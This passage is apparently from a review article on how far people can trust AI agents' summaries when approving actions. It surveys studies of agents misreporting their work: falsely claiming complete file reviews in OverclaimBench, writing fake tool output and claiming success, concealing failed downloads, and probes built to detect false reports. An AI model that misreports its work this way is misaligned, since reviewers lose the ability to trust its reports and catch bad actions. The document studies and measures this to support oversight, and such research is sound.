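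Gong and colleagues still found a link between low scores and rejection after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the evidence is observational, and a bad description and a rejection can have the same cause. An agent that gives up halfway may leave a description of work it never did and a change that nobody would merge. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty, which suggests that some of the requests had empty diffs, and a maintainer would reject those however well the agent described them.

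Flagged requests also had slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, though one would expect more if maintainers were disputing the descriptions. But *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists changes inconsistent with the title or description among maintainers' complaints about contributions they considered low-quality AI output. Maintainers had closed most of those requests without comment, so their reasons are usually unknown.

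Maintainers took an average of 55.8 hours to merge flagged requests, compared with 16.0 for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request, but this is elapsed time, and most of it may be waiting. A few very slow requests also seem to raise the average, since the 112 of the 115 merged requests covered in the breakdown by agent took about 34 hours on average.

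### Are people's descriptions any better?

Gong and colleagues didn't score human-written pull requests, so their 1.7% has no human baseline. Two other studies used the same collection to compare agents with people, and both relied on textual similarity. In this method, a model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Texts with more closely matching embeddings get a higher similarity score.

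*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with the changed lines in 24,014 agent-written and 5,081 human-written pull requests. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one embedding model, and 0.83 and 0.78 with another. Agents also scored slightly higher on two measures based on shared words. The study covered only merged requests, so it leaves out the rejected ones, where Gong and colleagues found most of their mismatches.

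*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found more mixed results in smaller samples. It compared descriptions with code both for whole pull requests and for individual commits, the saved sets of edits that make up a pull request, each with its own short message. For commits, the median similarity between message and code was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For whole pull requests, people scored slightly higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.86 for agents. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual steps precisely but struggle to combine them into an overall account.

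That is plausible, but a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence for it. The score for whole pull requests compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so it doesn't fall if an agent leaves a change out of both the description and the messages.

Textual similarity is a poor way to find omissions. Suppose 299 lines of a diff add a reporting page and one line makes the customer database public. A description that mentions only the reporting page matches nearly everything in the diff. An embedding condenses the whole diff into one list of numbers, and the line about the database probably has little effect on it. Adding a sentence about the database to the description might not raise the similarity score, even though the reviewer needs that sentence. Similarity scores can also miss wrong numbers, since "raise the limit to €1,000" and "raise the limit to €10,000" are almost the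 same text.

In the study by Ogenrwot and Businge, half of the agents' descriptions scored between 0.91 and 0.96 with the first embedding model, and the lowest scored 0.72. Gong and colleagues also tried an embedding model as another way to find mismatches. It flagged 60% of their pull requests, but only about one in twelve of the descriptions it flagged in the hand-labeled sample was misaligned.

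All three studies describe older agents. Pham and Ghaleb report that the agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then and may now be less likely to leave placeholder text or claim work they never did. It is harder to guess whether they also leave out less, because an agent can write a fluent and accurate description without knowing which detail the reviewer cares about.

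### Invented content in commit messages

In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) had three models write commit messages for the same 268 code changes, and people judged the messages against the code. Between 14.2% and 21.6% of each model's messages contained hallucinations, and most of these contradicted the change. One message read "fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3", but the code added support for versions below 3.

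These rates are much higher than the overall 1.7% in the pull request study, more likely because the models were weak by current standards than because the descriptions were read more closely. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and the models worked from snippets of changed code, whereas a coding agent can draw on the record of its own work. Closer reading probably isn't the main reason, because Gong and colleagues also read 600 descriptions and judged only 7% of them misaligned, even though their sample overrepresented low-scoring descriptions.

 

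The study has no category for omissions. Liu and colleagues counted a message as free of hallucination if it was informative and didn't conflict with the code, even when it differed from the message a person had written. Depending on the model, between 42.5% and 48.1% of messages fell into that group. An accurate message that left out the most important line of a change would also be counted as free of hallucination.

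In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026), people generally rated model-written commit messages above human-written ones. Giving the model the linked issue, the report of the problem to fix, made the messages clearer and more complete. But a commit may include changes that go beyond the issue, and a model that relies on the issue could miss them. A reader who rates the message for clarity may not notice the omission.

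### Payments, commands, databases and email

The closest measurement for payments comes from Ethereum, a public ledger on which people trade digital assets. In *TxSum* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models explained 187 complex transactions averaging 12.7 transfers each. When a model wrote its explanation in a single pass, experts judged that it described the overall outcome correctly in 71.2% of cases, but the individual transfers faithfully in only 53.4%.

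The researchers' own system looked up documentation and checked its drafts against the transaction record. It raised these figures to 76.0% and 75.1%, but sometimes left out small fees or implicit approvals. An approval on Ethereum lets another account or program spend the user's assets later, so omitting one can be consequential.

An invoice payment is much simpler than the transactions Peng and colleagues studied, which all had at least five transfers. An ordinary bank payment has one payee, one account and one amount. Models should make fewer mistakes when describing it, and a rendering can show all the fields anyway.

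Wang (2026) found in *Approval Laundering* that the description shown with a shell command usually named the file the command touched, but a description can name the file without explaining the command's effect.

Comparable figures for database changes are hard to find, and none of these studies covers email. An email with a long attachment is probably more like a pull request than a simple payment, because most of its content is harmless but one detail can determine whether it should be sent. The pull request studies are therefore the best available guide to a case like Dana's, even though they are a poor measure of how often summaries leave out such a detail.

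## Can reviewers believe what an agent says it has checked?

Many summaries also describe work the agent did before it staged the action. A code change may come with "all tests pass", or a payment with "I checked the invoice". These claims can decide whether the action is approved, because a reviewer who believes them has little reason to look further. The evidence so far suggests reviewers shouldn't rely on them without a record of the work, especially when the checking was long and tedious.

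### What would confirm the claim?

Suppose the summary of Dana's email ended with "I checked the workbook and it contains only Q3 figures." A reviewer who opened the workbook would find the salary sheet and know the claim was wrong. But if there were no salary sheet, the workbook would look the same whether or not the agent had checked it. Similarly, a diff shows the changed lines but not whether anyone ran the tests.

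A reviewer can test an agent's claim to have checked something by repeating the check, which takes the time the claim was meant to save, or by reading a log of the agent's tool calls and their results.

| Claim | Record that would test it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The test command, its output and the version of the code it ran on | Whether the tests cover the change |
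| "I checked the invoice" | The invoice and the order, as the agent received them | Whether the model compared them correctly |
| "I reviewed every file" | The lines of each file that reached the model | Whether the model noticed the problems in them |

It matters which version of the code was tested, because an agent may edit it again after the tests pass. The log also has to come from the software around the model, because a model can convincingly imitate tool results. In one run described in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an agent that had to return an Amazon purchase wrote what looked like tool output, including return numbers, and reported success. The real log contained errors and no successful returns.

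### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports with their logs. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two involve vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next block of work from 519 documents. Every proprietary model could process each set of files at once, so limited capacity doesn't explain why those models skipped files.

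The researchers tested twelve models. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as touched if the agent received at least one line from it, found in no other file, through a tool result, even if the file had hundreds of lines. Lines read by subagents, the helpers an agent can delegate work to, also counted. Seeing only the file's name did not.

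In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files. It classed 409 reports (52.8%) as falsely claiming a complete review and 213 (27.5%) as omitting the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In the other 152, the agent reported that it hadn't covered everything.

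| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: false claim | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
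| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

Some of the false claims were far from the truth. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. The agents could always have reported honestly. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the folder that held most of the unread ones, so the reader knew where to look.

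Each scenario also contained one to four planted defects, such as a payments function that checked permission for only the first account in a batch. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The false claim probably doesn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, although their readers knew the review was partial. Their rate was higher partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

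The 32.4% also means that a true claim to have opened every file is weaker evidence than it sounds. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read fewer than half the lines.

### Does delegating the reading help?

Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest. With subagents, agents touched 97.3% of the files on average, up from 86.9% without them, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading 93.8% of the time, up from 80.7%. That increase came from the Claude models, while the GPT models were already above 90%.

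Delegation still reduced misleading reports overall, from 276 of 600 runs (46%) to 183 (about 31%), because incomplete reviews became less common. Disclosure may have worsened because the main agent passes on what its subagents tell it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

### How far do these results apply to approvals?

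The agents in OverclaimBench were writing reports at the end of a task, not asking for approval. Those reports are fairly similar to a pull request description, which an agent also writes after a long piece of work. They are less similar to a request to pay one invoice, because reading one invoice takes little effort. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may bias comparisons between models.

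Another limit is that a model judged the wording of the reports. The researchers had the model judge each report eight times, and all eight judgments agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or merely failed to mention the gap, so they hardly affect the 80.4%. But the model could still make the same mistake every time. The researchers also draw no conclusions about intent, because the logs show which lines reached an agent but not whether it meant to mislead anyone.

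### False claims of success in other settings

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines a simpler claim, that the task is done. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. In 616 of those failures (35.6%), the agent's closing message claimed a success that hadn't happened, such as a refund that wasn't in the database. These false claims appeared in 45% to 48% of failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The customer's ability to check may discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks allowed it, so other differences could explain the gap.

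Reviewers need to know what share of success claims are false. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of these claims were false overall, with rates of about 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom.

Advani also studied older models on tasks in simulated personal apps, such as shopping and music. In 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded a final status, it recorded success. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished.

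Zhang and colleagues used similar apps but put the agents under pressure. In some runs a message claimed authority over the task, and in others a tool failed or a limit restricted what the agent could look up. The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misled in 15.0% of runs and its successor GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, in 1.7%, so newer models may be better. But a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another, since Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs.

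The evidence from real work comes from programmers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that tests or an upload had succeeded when the developer could see they hadn't. That is about 18 such episodes per 100 sessions. The true number is probably higher, because the study could count only false claims that a developer noticed and objected to.

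Misreporting also made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, though problems of all kinds became less frequent. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents became less honest, because misreporting was more common in command-line sessions, which became a larger part of the data over time. When Tang and colleagues looked at command-line and code-editor sessions separately, neither increase was statistically significant.

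### What system cards report

AI developers release a new model with a system card, which describes how the model behaved in their tests. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models now include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors OpenAI found in coding work.

The most encouraging figure comes from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, as reported in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 also falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. The two tests measure different things, so a reviewer can't use the 4.6% figure to predict how the model will report on a long review.

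The same card covers Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the card's account of 886 real sessions inside Anthropic. Recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

Later cards report related problems. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false.

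### Why might agents claim work they haven't done?

A common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final report, a false claim of a complete review can score higher than an honest account of a partial one. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI, which said its earlier model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't forward a shipping label, wrote a fake one, and reported success. It received a higher task score than an agent that told the user about the problem.

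This is the best-supported explanation, but it isn't proven for current models. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The training may have been too narrow, or rewards may be only part of the cause.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest that false claims may never have come up in training. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, nothing would have taught them the difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it. False claims would then appear only on longer or more tedious tasks. This fits the finding that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. Advani's results on app tasks fit less well, because false claims made up 88.2% of the failures on the easiest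 tasks and 70.1% on the hardest.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models, most of them released in 2025, 200 tasks with broken tools or with missing or unsuitable files. When the agents couldn't open the file they needed, they failed to say so in 62.5% of cases on average. Telling three of the models to report problems and not to guess reduced this concealment, from 77.5% to 30.0% for one of them. The researchers propose that agents don't treat errors seriously enough. A failed download appears as one line of text among many, and the agent carries on as if it were a minor glitch. But some agents had clearly registered the failure. One gave a specific dose after its log recorded "Dose found: None".

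Theways users phrase requests can also affect how honestly agents report. When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, concealment by the same three models fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Approval screens could have a similar problem, because a form that accepts only "passed" or "failed" gives an agent no place to write that it couldn't run the tests. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception when prompts pressed agents to report success than when prompts were neutral. One such prompt warned that honestly reporting unfinished code would bring a penalty.

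Finally, some false claims may be honest mistakes. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a faulty proof and asked it to approve it. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change, then approved the proof and said it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognized a familiar proof and assumed that this version was the same. A log would not reveal this mistake, because it would show that the model had read every line.

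### Can developers tell a mistake from a lie?

The right fix for a false report depends on whether the agent was dishonest. If the software dropped a failed test result before the agent wrote its summary, developers need to fix the software. They need to change the model or its instructions if the agent received the result but dishonestly wrote "all tests passed."

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose making the distinction between false and dishonest claims a routine part of software testing. They define an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time it makes the claim. In their example, the model claims "All tests passed", but the log records a failed test, which proves the claim false. To show an honesty bug, the tester also needs evidence of what the model believed, such as a line in its original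 reasoning acknowledging the failure. Without that evidence, the result is inconclusive.

This proposal is untested, and it would help developers more than reviewers. A reviewer who approves a broken release suffers the same damage whether the agent lied or made a mistake. The definition also excludes omissions, so an agent that did not mention 85 files it hadn't read would not have an honesty bug.

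### Detecting false reports inside the model

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete or unavailable, so researchers have also looked at the model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a probe, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to estimate the risk of a false report.

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents probes for three small open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each probe combines the model's internal state at the first step of the task, over the last few steps and at the final report. The probes gave a randomly chosen misleading run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one 90.9% to 93.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the models that judged the same runs by reading them did so 82.5% to 84.4% of the time.

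The score may be partly inflated. All the misleading runs came from tasks with broken tools or unavailable files, while many of the faithful runs came from tasks where everything worked. The probes may therefore have learned to detect that something had gone wrong in the task, as well as false reports, although the faithful runs also included honest reports of failure.

Xu and colleagues then used the probe to trigger corrections. When the risk score passed a threshold, the software instructed the agent to check its progress or its report against the evidence. Across two models and three kinds of prompt, the average share of runs with misleading reports fell from 56.9% to 16.3%. Asking for honesty alone lowered the rate to between 33% and 38%, and adding the probe lowered it to between 10% and 14%. The study compared the probe with different prompts but not with checking every report, so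 it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the probe.

Zhang and colleagues tested a probe on runs by Gemini models. Because those models' internal states aren't public, they fed the transcripts through a different, open-weight model and probed its internal state. The probe scored 0.979 at ranking runs with false claims above the others. But when they set it to raise false alarms on only 2% of harmless turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with false claims, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The test included only 37 such runs. A company that rents a model over the internet could use this method without access to the model's internals, although the probe would miss many false claims at those settings.

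## Does an explanation make people approve more readily?

An approval request often gives a reason along with the action. Adding "so she can prepare for Thursday's meeting" to "Email Dana the Q3 summary" gives the reviewer no more information about the recipients or the attachment, but it may make the request easier to approve. Studies of phone permissions and AI advice suggest that reasons often have this effect, though not always. In several, people approved more often or felt more confident when they saw an explanation, even if it didn't help them tell a good request from a bad one.

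More approvals aren't a problem in themselves. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 staged actions are bad. Without explanations, a reviewer approves 90% of the good actions and 50% of the bad ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 98% and 70%. The number of correct decisions rises from 892 to about 966, because the reviewer rejects far fewer good actions. But the reviewer catches only 30% of the bad actions instead of 50%, so four more go through. A study that reports only approvals or overall accuracy can therefore miss the drop in the catch rate, which matters most here.

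### Reasons in phone permission prompts

When a phone app requests access to the user's location or camera, the user can allow or deny it, and the app's developer can add a sentence saying why the app needs it. This resembles approving an action from the agent's own account of it, because the developer wants the user to say yes and the user usually can't check the sentence. Most permission requests have no right answer, though, so experiments on them can show whether reasons raise approval but not whether they lead people to make mistakes.

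Tan and colleagues ran an early experiment in 2014 with 772 smartphone users and requests for six kinds of data. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) reports that people approved more requests when the prompt included a reason, whatever the reason said. *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528* (Xu), a set of student slides about the experiment, gives approval rates of 74% with a reason and 66% without. According to the slides, Tan and colleagues also tried 14 different reasons for an invented app, Party Planner, and found no significant difference in approval. If each person saw one of the 14, only about 55 people saw each, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between good and bad reasons.

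In *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), 473 people used mock-up apps that asked for permission either at launch or when the user reached the relevant feature. Giving a reason raised approval and made people feel better about their decisions, and both effects were stronger at launch. That makes sense, because someone who has just tapped "scan document" already knows why the app needs the camera. The reasons described how and why the app would use the data, so the result doesn't show that an empty reason would work as well.

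The largest difference appears in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), which used an app to record the permission decisions of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions on their own phones for 30 days. They denied 15.4% of requests without an explanation and 7.1% of those with one. The link remained after the researchers controlled for other factors, but they didn't assign the explanations at random. Only 15% of apps gave one, and those apps may simply have been better made. The count of denials also leaves out refusals made on an app's own explanation screen, because the app then never triggers the phone's official prompt.

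Berke and Johnson's own experiment, with 2,579 Android users in the United States, found that giving a reason for a location request had no detectable effect on whether people allowed it. Participants saw prompts from an invented wallpaper app, which didn't need their location, a local news app, which needed only their general area, and a ride-sharing app, which needed their exact position. Some prompts gave no reason. Others gave an informative one, mentioned advertising, or said only "Your location is needed for app functionality." The type of app clearly mattered. People denied access to the wallpaper app 42.9% of the time, the news app 16.9% and the ride-sharing app 2.4%.

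People may not have read the reasons. Afterwards, only 32% could pick out the reason they had just seen from six options, where guessing would give about 17%. Berke and Johnson repeated the analysis with just those people and still found no effect. But that second analysis covered only the ride-sharing app, whose request almost everyone approved, so a reason could hardly have raised approval further. The wallpaper app is a better test, since more than two in five people refused its request. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may read more carefully when an app is asking for their real location.

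*When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027) appears to report the same experiment, so its result isn't an independent confirmation. Smith and Jain add that reasons that didn't mention advertising improved people's opinion of Android, even though decisions stayed the same. They also surveyed 323 Android developers. Many expected reasons to increase approvals, and a recurring worry was that apps would give dishonest ones. That worry has some basis, because Xueqing Liu and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, analyzed about 83,000 Android apps and found that a significant proportion of the explanations stated an incorrect purpose.

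### Which words persuade?

Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, varied the wording of the reason instead of comparing requests with and without one. They built 320 versions of a permission request from phrases common in real apps and showed four to each of 960 people. Some versions named a feature, such as scanning documents, while others said only that the app needed access to work correctly. Naming the feature made people feel better informed but didn't significantly raise approval.

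Approval was more likely in versions that added an unsupported promise, "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone". The odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal) were 1.43 times as high with this sentence. The plainest version had odds of 1.76, or about 64% approval, and multiplying those odds by 1.43 gives about 72%. Telling people they could change their mind later also raised approval, with an odds ratio of 1.28.

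A sentence pointing to the privacy policy on the developer's website didn't change people's decisions, but it made them feel better informed, even though it gave no information about the request and contained no link. Elbitar and colleagues call this finding "somewhat worrisome". An agent could easily have a similar effect by ending a summary with "No sensitive data is included" or "See the log for details". The first claim might be true, but the reviewer would need a record to verify it, as with an agent's claim to have checked a workbook.

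In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to go ahead of people about to use a photocopier. For a small number of pages, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, and better than none. For a larger number, the empty reason didn't help. If approvals work the same way, which is a lot to infer from this experiment, an empty reason would matter most for requests that seem too small to think about. A summary that understates the scope of an action can make a large request seem small.

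### Right and wrong advice

Experiments on AI advice can measure mistakes because the advice is either right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance.

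Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the effect of an explanation depends on how much effort checking takes. Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. When the explanation saved little or no effort in checking, people had little reason to use it.

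The two results are consistent. A sentence such as "this payment settles an outstanding invoice" gives the reviewer little to check. "This payment settles invoice 1047, €1,200, due Friday", next to a copy of the invoice, lets the reviewer compare the amounts in a few seconds. Both are explanations, but probably only the second would help a reviewer catch a wrong payment.

Another approach changes when people see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as asking them to decide before showing them the advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. Delaying the advice targets anchoring, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe as the tendency to agree with an AI's decision more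 often when people see it before forming their own. Anchoring is hard to avoid in an approval request because the agent has chosen the action before the reviewer considers it. A screen could still show the recipients and attachments first and the agent's reason only when the reviewer asks for it.

These experiments used AI systems much simpler than today's agents. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test with a language model, though an old one (a 2023 version of GPT-4). The researchers gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and told them the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. This made no difference to participants' overall accuracy, but improved it when the model was wrong. That could be a good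 tradeoff for approvals, because missing a bad action usually does more harm than delaying a good one.

In the second study, people read long answers from the model and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Some also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but this didn't help overall. Giving reviewers a way to look things up may therefore not be enough, because someone who expects the agent to be right can search for support and stop when they find it.

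Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. Part of the gain could come from a simple strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise trust the model. A payroll manager who knows what is in Dana's workbook could use that strategy successfully, but someone who doesn't know would just approve whatever the agent proposes.

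### Three studies of people checking an agent

The closest evidence on agents comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web and runs code for a user. Magentic-UI displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

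In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once, including adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart. One participant also added garlic puffs and fries, and according to the log, the cart contained three items. The participant believed the log, but the browser, which was available the whole time, showed only two. This was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the pizza task.

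The other tasks went worse. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna appetizer recipes failed, as did ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants affected noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

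For the second study, the researchers made three shorter kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's finished answer was correct. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The full log was always available.

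| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification, but they also took over two minutes longer than with the other formats. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the format, because each format came with its own three tasks, and the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. The best and worst formats also differed by only six wrong answers. Participants could answer that they didn't have enough information, and the researchers accepted this as correct for some tasks.

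On average, people liked the original Magentic-UI display least, but the eight who ranked the designs by how well they supported checking put it first because of its detail. They ranked specification second and flowchart last.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study combined the best parts in a new interface, which listed requirements and assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked every item to highlighted passages in the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, then a leading model.

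Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, when people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing this 41-second reduction by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.65 after the correction. Across all answers, the time saving was smaller (*g* = −0.29).

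Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, an effect of 0.18. The effect on confidence was 0.56 overall and 0.85 when people approved a wrong answer. The counts of each kind of judgment, which can be calculated from the reported percentages and averages, are less encouraging than the overall accuracy.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected by mistake | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
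| Average confidence when approving a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The catch rate didn't change, and the gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people no longer rejected. With the original display, people were also noticeably less confident about the wrong answers they approved than about the right ones, but that difference disappeared with the new interface. A company that asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would have lost a useful warning sign.

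The study is too small to settle any of this, though it does suggest a problem to look for. With 24 wrong answers per interface, the true catch rate could have risen or fallen by 20 percentage points without showing up clearly. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. The interval for the time saved on correctly identified errors also includes zero. The 0.85 effect on participants' confidence is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and its interval starts at about zero. Several of those judgments may also have come from the same person, which would further weaken the evidence.

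The conditions may also have favored the original display. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which could have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use. But the researchers wrote the requirements and highlights by hand, which an automatic system might do less well. The new interface also relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent falsely recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have contributed to the false confidence.

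### Why does a reasonable process persuade people?

In the second study, people who approved a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another approved because the agent had visited a sensible website and looked in the right directory. Others cited the amount of supporting evidence on the screen, although some of them hadn't opened all of it. Fewer people cited a reasonable process in the third study, but some still did.

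A sensible plan is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because agents often have one even when they get the answer wrong. In the recipe task, looking through the site's appetizers was the right approach, but the agent usually failed because it didn't scroll down far enough. A flowchart with a box labeled "search appetizers" would look the same whether or not it had scrolled far enough.

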